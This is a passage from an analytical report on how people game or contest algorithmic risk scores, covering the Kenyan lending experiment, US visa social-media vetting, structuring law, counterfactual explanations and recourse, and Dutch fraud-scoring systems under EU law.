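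An agency wouldn't need an experiment on this scale to find out which behaviours are easy to change. The researchers asked 177 people, among them academics and staff of the centre that ran the study, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. They overestimated how easy behaviour was to change, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. Welfare caseworkers could probably make similar guesses about their clients' files.

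An agency still won't think of every trick. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers a decision maker who knows only some of the things people can do and how much effort they take, and finds that a linear rule gives the best result in the worst case. That would favour something like the Kenyan rules over the 500 trees that Rotterdam used.

There is little sign that agencies use rules designed to anticipate how people will respond to them. Björkegren and colleagues believe theirs was the first test of such a rule on real decisions. Agencies and companies currently use cruder methods. They keep the rule secret, retrain it, or leave out features that seem too easy to change.

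### Who pays for the gaming

In the example with messages and training days, everyone raises their score by 36 points at a cost of €18. If the office pays €1 a point and wants to keep to its budget, it will take 36 points off everybody. People then get the same money as before, so they are €18 worse off. Anyone who didn't take part would be €36 worse off.

Unequal ability makes this worse. Suppose half of the people find gaming 2.5 times easier, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in Kenya. They gain 90 points at a cost of €45, while the others gain 36 at a cost of €18. The average gain is 63 points, so the office takes off 63. The result is:

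| | Change in payment | Cost of effort | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who find gaming easy | +€27 | €45 | −€18 |
| People who find it hard | −€27 | €18 | −€45 |
| People who don't respond | −€63 | €0 | −€63 |

Everyone loses, but honest or badly informed people lose most. The redesigned weights would make all of these losses smaller, so people who can't or won't game a rule can benefit from redesign. But redesign may also reduce the weight on the few features they could have used to correct an unfair score.

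Theorists have studied how these burdens fall on different groups. In 2019, Lily Hu and two colleagues proved that when one group finds it harder to change its data than another, an institution that anticipates gaming will wrongly reject some members of that group and wrongly accept some members of the other. The same year, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when an institution protects itself by setting a stricter threshold, people who deserve a good decision, such as innocent people in risk scoring, must do more to get one.

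The method of Björkegren and colleagues has an optional term that lets an agency account for the burden gaming places on the people being scored. Including it generally leads to different weights. They point out that a company interested only in its profits may be content with a rule that makes everybody waste time. A public body has less justification for using such a rule.

In Colombia, the money spent on about 3 million people with altered scores could have paid for more help for families whose unaltered scores were below the threshold.

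### Secrecy and disclosure

Agencies often defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published rule, and some evidence supports them. In Colombia, the gap appeared after officials learned the formula. In Indonesia, where the formula was secret, the effect was small and brief. In Kenya, publishing the weights of an ordinary rule made the rule clearly worse.

But secrecy works less well against people who have inside knowledge or a strong reason to work out the rule. Colombia's central government did not publish its formula nationwide, but it gave the formula to local officials, which was enough to allow manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a Bloomberg report about a swindler who studied a phone lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule and took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy therefore tends to stop ordinary people, who cannot do this, from making even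 legitimate changes, while the best-organised offenders may get round it.

The EU's data protection law also requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. Agencies can't easily publish a rule just to test the effect of complying, because they can't make it secret again. With the Kenyan method, an agency can estimate how easily people can change each feature, then use those estimates to calculate how a rule would perform if published. The result is an upper limit on how much disclosure would increase error, because it assumes that nobody would have worked out the secret rule. For the three goals together, the calculated increase was 4%, and the increase in the experiment was 8%.

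Those numbers don't carry over to a government risk score. A benefit or a residence permit is worth much more than three dollars a week, so people would try harder, and a welfare file has different features from a phone. The more useful general principle is that disclosure reduces accuracy only to the extent that people can change the features that matter.

By that standard, Rotterdam had a weak case for secrecy. The most influential features in its scoring were age, language and family history, so publishing them would have told claimants a lot about how the city judged them but given them little they could change. The city might have been right to worry about the fields its own staff filled in, since a caseworker who knew the weights could have protected or harmed a client by choosing what to write down.

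## When hiding becomes a reason for suspicion

Redesigning a rule, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya, reduces what people can gain by changing their data. An agency can also hold the change against them. If its staff or software can tell who has disguised or withheld information, the agency can record that as another feature in its risk scoring.

### How a disguise becomes a feature

The agency first needs a way to detect hiding. A small classifier can pick out altered photographs almost without error, and anyone can see that an account is private or a message is encrypted. Staff then add a yes/no column for hiding to the records of past cases and retrain the model. If the people marked "yes" turned out to be offenders more often than others, the new model raises the score of everyone marked "yes", whatever they were hiding.

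Suppose an agency scores 100,000 people, and 1% of them are targets, meaning they did what the agency is looking for. Of the targets, 20% disguise their data, but only 2% of the others do, perhaps because they dislike being watched.

| | Disguise their data | Don't disguise it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Others | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Share who are targets | 9.2% | 0.8% | 1% |

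A person with a disguise therefore has about a 9% chance of being a target, compared with 1% for a person picked at random. The agency learns this without seeing what the disguise hides. If it treated all 2,180 people with disguises as targets, it would still be wrong about the 1,980 (91%) who are innocent.

If h is the share of targets who hide something and k the share of others who do, hiding multiplies the odds of being a target by h ÷ k. Here that is 20 ÷ 2, so odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99. Hiding raises the odds only if targets do it more often than everybody else, however many people hide in total.

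### Why ordinary users make a disguise safe

Keeping everything else the same and changing only how many innocent people use the disguise gives:

| Others who disguise their data | People with a disguise | Targets among them | Targets among people without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,180 | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5,150 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10,100 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
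| 40% | 39,800 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

If 20% of ordinary people used the disguise, using it would be no evidence either way, and above 20% it would be weak evidence of innocence. Reaching 20% would take another 17,820 ordinary people, who have little reason to volunteer. The first of them would go from looking like everybody else to belonging to a group with a 9% risk. Recruiting for collective action is hard because early members bear a burden for little benefit, and it is harder here because they also attract suspicion.

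A small group of users can also shrink as its lowest-risk members leave. Suppose the disguise hides everything else in a person's record, so the agency can only assign them the group's average of 9%. That helps someone whose open record would put them at 30% but hurts someone whose open record would put them at 0.5%. If the second person gives up the disguise, the average among the remaining users rises, and the user whose open record looks least risky then has a reason to give it up too.

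Software that disguises everybody's data by default avoids both problems. Nobody has to volunteer, and h and k are both close to 100%, so their ratio is close to 1. An individual who installs a specialist tool still faces both problems, however well the tool fools the original model.

Detection errors also bring suspicion on people who never disguised themselves. If the agency's detector catches 80% of the disguises in the first table and wrongly marks 1% of the people without one, it marks about 2,720 people. About 970 of them are innocent people who changed nothing. The share of targets among those marked falls to about 6%, which is still six times the average.

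An agency's own checks can make a harmless habit look like a warning sign. Suppose 20% of both groups use the disguise. If the agency checks half of the people with a disguise and a tenth of the rest, it finds 100 targets among the 20,000 disguised people and 80 among the other 80,000. If it records everyone it didn't check as honest, the recorded rates are 0.5% and 0.1%, so a model trained on them would treat disguised people as five times as risky. Using only the cases it checked would give a rate of 1% for people with and without the disguise.

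### Private accounts in US visa vetting

The US State Department, in its written instructions to consular officers, treats hidden data as a reason for suspicion. The instructions guide officers' judgement rather than a risk score, but the inference is the same.

The State Department's *Enhanced vetting for All Nonimmigrant Visa Applicants Traveling to Harvard University* (2025), a cable sent to embassies and consulates on 30 May, required officers to consider whether private accounts, or "the lack of any online presence", might reflect evasiveness and call the applicant's credibility into question. The department called this a pilot.

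Less than three weeks later, it extended the review to all student and exchange visitor visas in the State Department's *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025). The public text of this cable is a transcription that circulated among immigration lawyers. It is very likely accurate, because The Jakarta Post's *Trump administration tightens social media vetting for foreign students* (2025) and George Washington University's *U.S. Resumes Student and Scholar Visa Appointments with New Vetting Guidelines* (2025) quote matching passages. The procedure is:

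1. An officer interviews the applicant. If the applicant is otherwise eligible, the officer formally refuses the visa for the time being.
2. The officer asks the applicant to make all social media accounts public and warns that limited visibility could look like an effort to hide something.
3. The same officer searches the applicant's entire online presence, and compares it with the application and the interview.
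4. The officer saves screenshots of anything relevant, in case someone later changes or deletes it.
5. If an account stays private, the officer treats this like any other failure to provide requested information, and must consider whether it "reflects evasiveness".

In its June cable, the department no longer listed having no online presence as a possible sign of evasiveness. It said only that local staff could help officers judge the credibility of such applicants, presumably because they know how common it is in their country to have no accounts. The department did not order officers in either cable to refuse someone just for having private accounts or none. But officers should refuse a visa unless they are "completely satisfied" that the applicant is credible, so any doubt counts against the applicant.

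The policy now covers far more people. According to the March 2026 version of the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026), it already applied to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependants, and would extend on 30 March to fiancés, religious workers, diplomats' domestic workers, and victims and witnesses, among others. In September, the department updated the notice to add foreign journalists, along with Canadian and Mexican professionals and their dependants, from 1 October. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) notes that the department did not explain exactly how it would evaluate anyone's online activity.

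By this arithmetic, a private account should normally be very weak evidence for an officer, since many ordinary people have one. But most people who want a visa will comply with a request to open their accounts, so k falls among applicants and the few accounts that stay private look more unusual. People with something to hide can also comply, after deleting the relevant posts. The accounts that remain private may belong mainly to people who object on principle or who are hiding from someone else, such as a trafficker or an abusive former partner. The department offered no evidence in either cable that applicants with private accounts are more likely to break the terms of a visa.

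People also have reason to hide lawful opinions. In *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, Lewis (2026) reports that the administration cancelled the visas of foreign students who took part in pro-Palestinian activism. The State Department also said it had revoked six people's visas over their comments on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A worried applicant can leave such posts public, make them private and look evasive, or alter them. Rewriting posts with a tool like the one from Staab and colleagues keeps the account public, but the applicant could lose credibility if the new versions don't match the application or an officer's screenshots.

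### Privacy protests and police suspicion

US police officers face a similar question when someone on the street avoids them. In *Privacy Protests*, a 2013 law review article, Joh gives that name to legal steps people take to thwart government surveillance for reasons unrelated to crime. Her examples range from using the anonymity network Tor to burning one's garbage. A protest differs from a criminal's precautions in the intention behind it, which an officer can't see. Drug dealers and political activists both like prepaid phones, for instance.

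Under the Fourth Amendment, officers need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, which is more than a hunch but less than the evidence needed for an arrest. Joh traces how the Supreme Court has treated evasive behaviour:

- In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), it accepted that behaviour consistent with innocence can contribute to reasonable suspicion.
- In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), it held that refusing to cooperate with the police is not enough for a stop without something more.
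- In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), it upheld the stop of a man who ran when he saw police cars in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. It relied on both his flight and the neighbourhood.

So an officer can count evasion as one factor among several, much as a scoring model might give it a positive weight too small to reach the threshold alone. This protection is weak, because the second factor can be as common as living in a poor neighbourhood. Visa applicants lack even this, since an officer may count their refusal to open an account against them.

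Wardlow had a gun, so the officer's suspicion of him proved right. But judges see an unrepresentative set of cases, because people whom the police search and release rarely end up in criminal court. Joh cites figures from New York, where police made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011 and immediately released 88% of the people they stopped. Officers gave "furtive movement" as a reason for just over half of the stops. The figures don't show how those stops compared with the rest, but most people who looked evasive to an officer had evidently done nothing that led to an arrest.

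The same reasoning was being applied to digital surveillance by 2009. Under procedures that leaked in 2013, the National Security Agency could keep domestic messages it had collected by accident if they were encrypted, so encrypting a message made the agency more likely to keep it. Joh thinks such inferences matter most when officials have no particular suspect and are searching for suspicious patterns, as in counterterrorism. Risk scoring is usually this kind of search.

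Joh wants legislatures, courts and police trainers to recognise privacy protests, because they show where people think surveillance has gone too far. But the law can't protect protesters without also protecting some offenders who behave identically. A court or legislature could limit how much weight officials give to evasion. The adoption figures suggest that such a limit would reduce accuracy only slightly where a habit is already common, and more where almost only offenders have it.

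### When the purpose is the offence

Avoiding a government report on one's banking can be a crime in itself. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it an offence to split up a transaction to evade that report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person does so while breaking another law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

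The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a man who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. When he returned with $100,000 in cash to pay, he learned that the casino and the banks would have to report it. He then bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks. A jury convicted him, although prosecutors never alleged that the cash came from a crime.

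The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. Under the wording at the time, prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. The majority thought an innocent person might not know. It gave the example of a shop owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that the report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

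Congress changed the law that September. According to *Structuring*, an archived Justice Department guide, prosecutors now only have to prove that the person acted to evade the report. The shop owner in the Court's example would therefore be committing an offence today, even if she paid all her taxes.

Her case is a simple example of a protective alteration. She knows the threshold and changes something within her control to stay below it, and every deposit slip is true. This is still illegal, even though she has done nothing the report is meant to uncover. The law on structuring doesn't generally cover people who change their behaviour to lower a risk score, but it shows that a government can ban an honest change because of the reason for it.

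It also shows how much depends on the rule being avoided. The Court recalled an 1862 tax of two cents on cheques for $20 or more. Someone who owed $20 could legally avoid the tax by paying with two $10 cheques.

### Withholding, misleading and lying

Joh separates blocking, which keeps information from the police, from masking, which gives them false or misleading clues. Putting a phone in a refrigerator blocks its signal, while using a device that reports a false location is masking. Immigration law draws a similar line. Under the State Department's *Interpretation of the Term Misrepresentation* (1998), a misrepresentation requires an active step, such as giving a false answer or submitting evidence that contains false information, so silence doesn't count. A later version of the department's manual, which Open Casebook reproduces, keeps the rule on silence and specifies that the person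 must have misled a US official on their own application.

The legal information site AllLaw warns that giving false information can lead the government to refuse a visa and quite possibly every later application. People in the United States who help someone falsify an application can be prosecuted, which is a concern for any advice centre or software developer that offers to help. A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the US government about something that matters to its decision.

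Some alterations from earlier experiments and rules would fall on different sides of these lines:

| What the person does | Is anything they tell an official false? | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an account private after a request to open it | No | Lawful, but an officer may doubt their credibility |
| Rewords their own posts without making them untrue | No | Lawful in itself, but the older version may raise questions |
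| Gives five stars to apps they have never used, to hide their city | No, unless they offer the ratings as evidence | Generally not a false statement to the government, though it may break the app store's rules |
| Answers "none" when a visa form asks about accounts they have | Yes | Misrepresentation |
| Splits a cash deposit to avoid a bank report | No | A crime because of its purpose |

An adversarial example may consist entirely of true information, such as a different choice of words, or it may require a false answer on a form. A false answer is more likely to be needed with administrative records, because small, true changes to a record are rarely enough to change the score. An innocent person who lies to avoid a false flag may give the agency its first real reason to act against them.

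### An arms race towards more invasive surveillance

Disguises that work may also change what governments collect. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe a scenario in four steps:

1. A state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest, and the protesters wear masks.
2. The state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces, and the protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns.
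3. The state hardens its models against the clothing, and the protesters wear adversarial glasses.
4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The protesters end up easier to track than when they started, because it is harder to disguise a walk than to cover a face. Albert and colleagues concede that adversarial glasses at a protest may seem far-fetched. They place much of the responsibility on people who secure such systems without asking who uses them. They do not conclude that protesters should stop resisting.

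One reply is that governments expand surveillance anyway. The Border Patrol added licence plate cameras and analysis of people's finances, though there was no sign that drivers had been fooling an earlier system. If a state would buy gait recognition as soon as it became cheap, the glasses did not cause step 4, and they may have given protesters some time. Each step also costs the state money. The scenario isn't based on data, so it can't show how often evasion speeds up a purchase.

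Joh's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on better technology. If enough people refuse to cooperate, the government may respond with more coercion or offer incentives to comply. US law on bank reports roughly followed this pattern. Congress introduced the reports in 1970, and people split their deposits to avoid them. Congress made splitting a crime in 1986, and later took less than nine months to undo the *Ratzlaf* decision. The State Department could likewise tell applicants to make private accounts public, so it needed no software to infer what was in them. Better adversarial examples would not help against a government that can demand the original data, unless courts or voters limit what it may demand.

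### Whether hardening harms the people being scored

Albert and colleagues also make a case against routinely hardening models. In 2019, the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". They ask whom it is supposed to be safe from. To a face recognition system, a protester in a mask and a bank robber in a mask are the same, so a defence that stops one stops the other. They give three examples of attacks that can serve the public:

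- Adversarial examples let photographers publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them to automatic identification.
- Membership inference, which tests whether a model's training data included a particular record, can show people that a company used their photo and help them bring a court case.
- Model inversion, which recovers private features from a model, may be one of the few ways to find out whether a secret credit model relies on race or sex.

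On this view, a researcher who publishes a better defence may help a government suppress dissent or hide discrimination, even if they only meant to improve security.

Whether hardening a model against adversarial examples helps or harms people depends on the system. Hardening a face recognition model that a government uses against protesters harms them, and it's hard to see an offsetting benefit. Hardening a welfare or loan model can also help the people it scores, because nearly identical applications become less likely to get opposite answers, though it may make the model somewhat less accurate.

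Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had already investigated, so anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the data would learn that the city had investigated that neighbour. A defence against the attack would have protected claimants' privacy but made it harder for outsiders to examine the model. Giving auditors direct access would avoid this conflict, because they could examine the model without attacking it.

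Albert and colleagues want companies to check customers' human rights records, turn some customers away, and refuse to harden systems for governments that use them against protesters. They also suggest products that log how customers use them and shut down when they detect misuse. They admit that voluntary measures have struggled to stop abuse in the commercial spyware industry, but they don't call for an end to robustness research. The measures may also fail in their own scenario, because the state defends its system with published research and a newly released toolkit and may never need a company's help.

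## Using the same search to contest a score

A scored person can also show an altered record openly to the agency, a court or a journalist. If a record that differs from theirs in only one field would not have been flagged, they can ask the agency to justify the difference. Searching for such a record is nearly the same as searching for an adversarial example.

### From adversarial example to explanation

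A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. In the example that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model, and the lender doesn't need to publish it. To find the altered record x′, a program minimises:

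λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real record, f(x′) is the score of the altered one, and y′ is the score the search is aiming for. The first term grows as the score misses the target, and the second grows as the record moves away from the original. The program raises λ, the weight on missing the target, until the score is close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

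d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ in field k. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in fields where people vary a lot, and adding up the absolute changes favours altering few fields. The formula fails for a yes/no field that most people answer the same way, because its MAD is zero, so someone has to set that distance by hand.

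Suppose a welfare office uses this invented rule and flags everyone who scores 0.60 or more:

score = 0.67 + 0.08 × missed appointments in the past year + 0.06 × overdue documents − 0.01 × age

A claimant aged 34 with three missed appointments and two overdue documents scores 0.69, and the target is 0.59. The MAD is 10 years for age and 1 for each of the other fields. Changing age by one MAD lowers the score more than changing any other field by one MAD, so the search changes age. It adds five years at λ = 100, 9.5 at λ = 1,000, and 9.95, which rounds to 10, at λ = 10,000.

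| Change | New score | Distance | Can the claimant do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from 34 to 44 | 0.59 | 1 | No |
| Overdue documents from 2 to 0 | 0.57 | 2 | Yes, by sending them in |
| Missed appointments from 3 to 1 | 0.53 | 2 | Only by waiting until two are more than a year old |

The nearest change is useless as advice, but it shows that the office would not have flagged an otherwise identical 44-year-old, which the claimant could use in a complaint. The change in the second row is useful as advice but gives weak grounds for a complaint. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different explanations, partly because the closest one may involve something they can't change.

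They call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They think the usual image methods use the wrong distance measure, because these methods make small changes to many numbers and often produce inputs that couldn't exist. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) sets out the formal equivalence and examines why the two seem so different. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), that paper attributes the difference to what the inputs mean, not to the mathematics. People can make sense of a ten-year change in age but not of a slightly brighter pixel. If that is right, adversarial examples and counterfactuals are nearly the same for administrative records, where every field has a meaning. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies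 conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent and derives limits on how much their results can differ.

### People with no way to change the result

Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a different decision by changing things within their control. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned it into a search with an extra condition:

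minimise cost(a) such that f(x + a) gives the desired result and a is in A(x)

The list a contains the person's changes, and A(x) is the set of changes they could actually make, serving the same purpose as the constraints in the tabular experiments. Standard optimisation software solves this problem for a linear model in under a tenth of a second. If there is no solution, the software proves that none exists, which can't be concluded just because another method fails to find a change.

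In the invented welfare office, a 22-year-old with two missed appointments and no overdue documents scores 0.61. They can't become older or undo the missed appointments, so nothing they do before the next review will remove the flag.

Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses only features people can change and doesn't give everybody the same answer. A single feature that people can't change can leave some of them without recourse. In one set of credit card data, the cause was a field recording whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that old defaults eventually stop counting against people.

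Recourse can also exist but be very hard to use. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on all ages and another without anyone under 35. To be approved, the median young adult turned down by the first model had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles of the population. For the second model, the figure was 66 percentiles.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, extended the test to any kind of model. Their program lists every record a person could reach and asks the model for its answer to each one. If all the answers are refusals, the person has no recourse. They ruled out only changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger or adding five years of account history without ageing. These are the shares of refused applicants for whom no feasible change would have worked:

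| Credit data | People in the data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (heloc) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The share of refused applicants without recourse depends heavily on the particular model. On the home equity data, the random forest and XGBoost were about equally accurate, so a lender could have reduced the number of people without recourse by choosing XGBoost. But a different XGBoost model, trained on the same data for a later study, left 53.1% of refused applicants without recourse.

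These are also minimum figures, because individuals face limits of their own. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that a particular person may be unable to change a feature that most people can, such as income or loan amount.

Simpler methods hide the problem. When Kothari and colleagues checked the logistic regression model for home equity loans with an older tool and only basic rules about valid changes, about 99% of refused applicants appeared to have recourse. Another popular tool proposed impossible changes to 42.1% of the applicants whom the XGBoost model refused.

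Ordinary explanations don't solve this either. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons, and often pick them with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a result. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) tested both methods on the logistic regression for home equity loans, with four reasons in each explanation. In 77% of the SHAP explanations and 93% of the LIME explanations, changing any single listed feature would not have got the applicant the loan.

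None of these datasets concerns welfare, policing or immigration, and nobody seems to have run the test on Rotterdam's model. That model relied mostly on fields that claimants couldn't change quickly, so the share of people without recourse could well have been higher than in lending. Recourse is also an odd remedy for a false positive, because someone flagged for fraud by mistake has nothing to put right and usually wants the agency to correct the score without having to change their life. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), a paper on how little choice automated decisions leave people, makes the related criticism that research on recourse usually begins after somebody else has decided what counts as a good result.

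### Altered inputs as audit evidence

An auditor can run the same search without limiting it to changes a person could make. Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. The changes the search found for black students included changing their race to white, but it never suggested changing a white student's race.

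That is good evidence that the network penalised black students. But an explanation that didn't mention race would not have shown that race had no effect, because a counterfactual describes only one way to reach a different result. To show that it has none, an auditor has to change race itself in many records and see whether the scores differ.

When a score's rules are public, an auditor sometimes needs no records. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined one such score, which Pennsylvania designed for sentencing. It uses 37 features and rates people with fewer than five points as low risk. The researchers let the search change a person's entire criminal history but not their age or sex. The search still found two groups, including men aged 21 to 25, that can never get a low-risk rating.

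Checking only the people in a dataset can miss others who can't change their result. On the home equity data, Lawless and colleagues divided applicants into 155 groups by their fixed traits. Based on the training records alone, everybody could change their result in 91.6% of the groups. A search of every possible record found that this was true in only 54.2%.

Altered inputs can also show that a model makes no sense. Cheon and colleagues found two refusals that a lender would struggle to defend. An XGBoost model would have approved one applicant, who had a monthly income of $4,100, only if they had earned at least $581 less. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%.

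The features that matter in an audit are often ones that people cannot change to evade a score. Claimants in Rotterdam could not change their sex or age, but journalists showed that the model treated people differently by changing those fields in copies of the data. An auditor can also spend months searching and only needs to find a pattern, whereas a person trying to evade a score needs a change that works on their own record before the agency scores it. If an audit leads an agency to drop a model, everyone benefits, but when one person avoids selection from a ranked list, someone else usually gets the visit instead.

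Audits are better documented than evasion, though their record is not as strong as these advantages suggest. Nobody seems to have documented a person escaping a government flag with a computed alteration. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since anyone who managed it would have good reason to keep quiet. Audits with altered inputs have produced detailed public findings, but mostly after the agency had stopped using the model.

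### What ended four Dutch systems

| System | When it ended | What ended it | Tests with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2020 | A court ruling | None, because the state kept the model secret |
| Fraud scorecard | 2020 nationally, later for a copy | Officials' worries about its image, then journalists' questions | Journalists rebuilt it after the national version had ended |
| Rotterdam's model | 2021 | Criticism, including from the city's audit office | Journalists published theirs in 2023 |
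| Amsterdam's pilot | 2023 | The city's own results | Played no known part in the decision |

SyRI linked data from several public bodies and produced reports on people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the Dutch state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to it. The court held this refusal against the government because it left the court unable to check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The plaintiffs won without showing that SyRI had wrongly flagged anybody.

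The fraud scorecard was a spreadsheet with a small program attached. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred municipalities used it over two decades, and its warning signs included driving a taxi, having little education and living in a poor neighbourhood. No outsider had ever validated it. Internal emails show that officials dropped it in 2020 because of how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

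Five municipalities near Utrecht kept using other software that ran the same calculation. After the journalists asked for comment, four of them said they would stop. This is the clearest case in this report of outside scrutiny ending the use of a score. The journalists had obtained the scorecard through freedom of information requests and published a version that lets anyone enter data and see the score. A claimant could have used the same tool to look for a lower score, but most of the known warning signs are hard to change.

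Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 about possible bias. Feathers notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public waited six years after the model's introduction for a full picture of how it worked. The journalists had asked governments across Europe for similar material, and only Rotterdam provided its model file. Their experiment came too late to help Rotterdam's claimants but gave other cities a reason to be careful.

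Amsterdam did what critics usually ask for and stopped when its own pilot went badly. The city compared how often the model wrongly flagged real applicants from different groups, which requires reliable data on outcomes but no altered records. Such testing probably does more than any outside audit to stop a bad model early, but it depends on the agency wanting to find the model's problems.

### Legal rights in late 2026

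Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the law more generously in two cases about credit scores.

The first, decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a human sign the refusal. It's less clear whether selection for a fraud check is serious enough to count. A surprise home visit is more likely to qualify than a request for bank statements.

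In the second case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

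The GDPR restricts governments less than credit agencies. A national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, and it can limit people's access to information to protect interests such as public security or social security funds. A separate directive covers police work, and the GDPR does not apply to national security.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The word "solely" limits the ban considerably, and the ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It probably wouldn't have covered Rotterdam's model either, because the model predicted irregularities of any kind, including honest mistakes, rather than crime specifically.

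The Act puts more general duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" uses, which include many systems for public benefits, law enforcement and migration. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* dates the amendment to 24 July, nine days before the deadline. The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. ETIAS may have even longer, because the Act's 2024 text gave it and other large EU databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in use before August 2027.

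The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them. They probably can't rely on it before the high-risk rules apply. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which doesn't guarantee a counterfactual.

Amnesty International went further in June 2026, when it called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and asked agencies to stop using them in the meantime. Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials, reports the call and says there is strikingly little evidence that the algorithms work. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) adds that the organisation considers them discriminatory and liable to produce misleading results that violate human rights law. A ban would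 help people who have no recourse, whereas a right to an explanation would only let them know they have none. It would also rule out models that are fairer than the caseworkers they replace, if any exist. Given the Dutch evidence, I would put the burden of proof on the agencies.

### Secret systems and people who never find out

All of this requires access to the model, or at least to its answers. Feathers describes how rarely outsiders get that access in the United States. Michigan's MiDAS system automatically denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of eligible people, and 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Ten years after its launch, lawyers fighting its decisions still weren't sure they had seen the actual algorithm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked agencies about Fraudcaster, a commercial fraud detection product. Some never replied, and others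 refused to release validation tests that their contracts required.

Secrecy also weakens the legal argument because a claimant who doesn't know which fields a model uses can't say which one to change. The court in The Hague inferred a violation from the refusal to disclose, but other courts may not.

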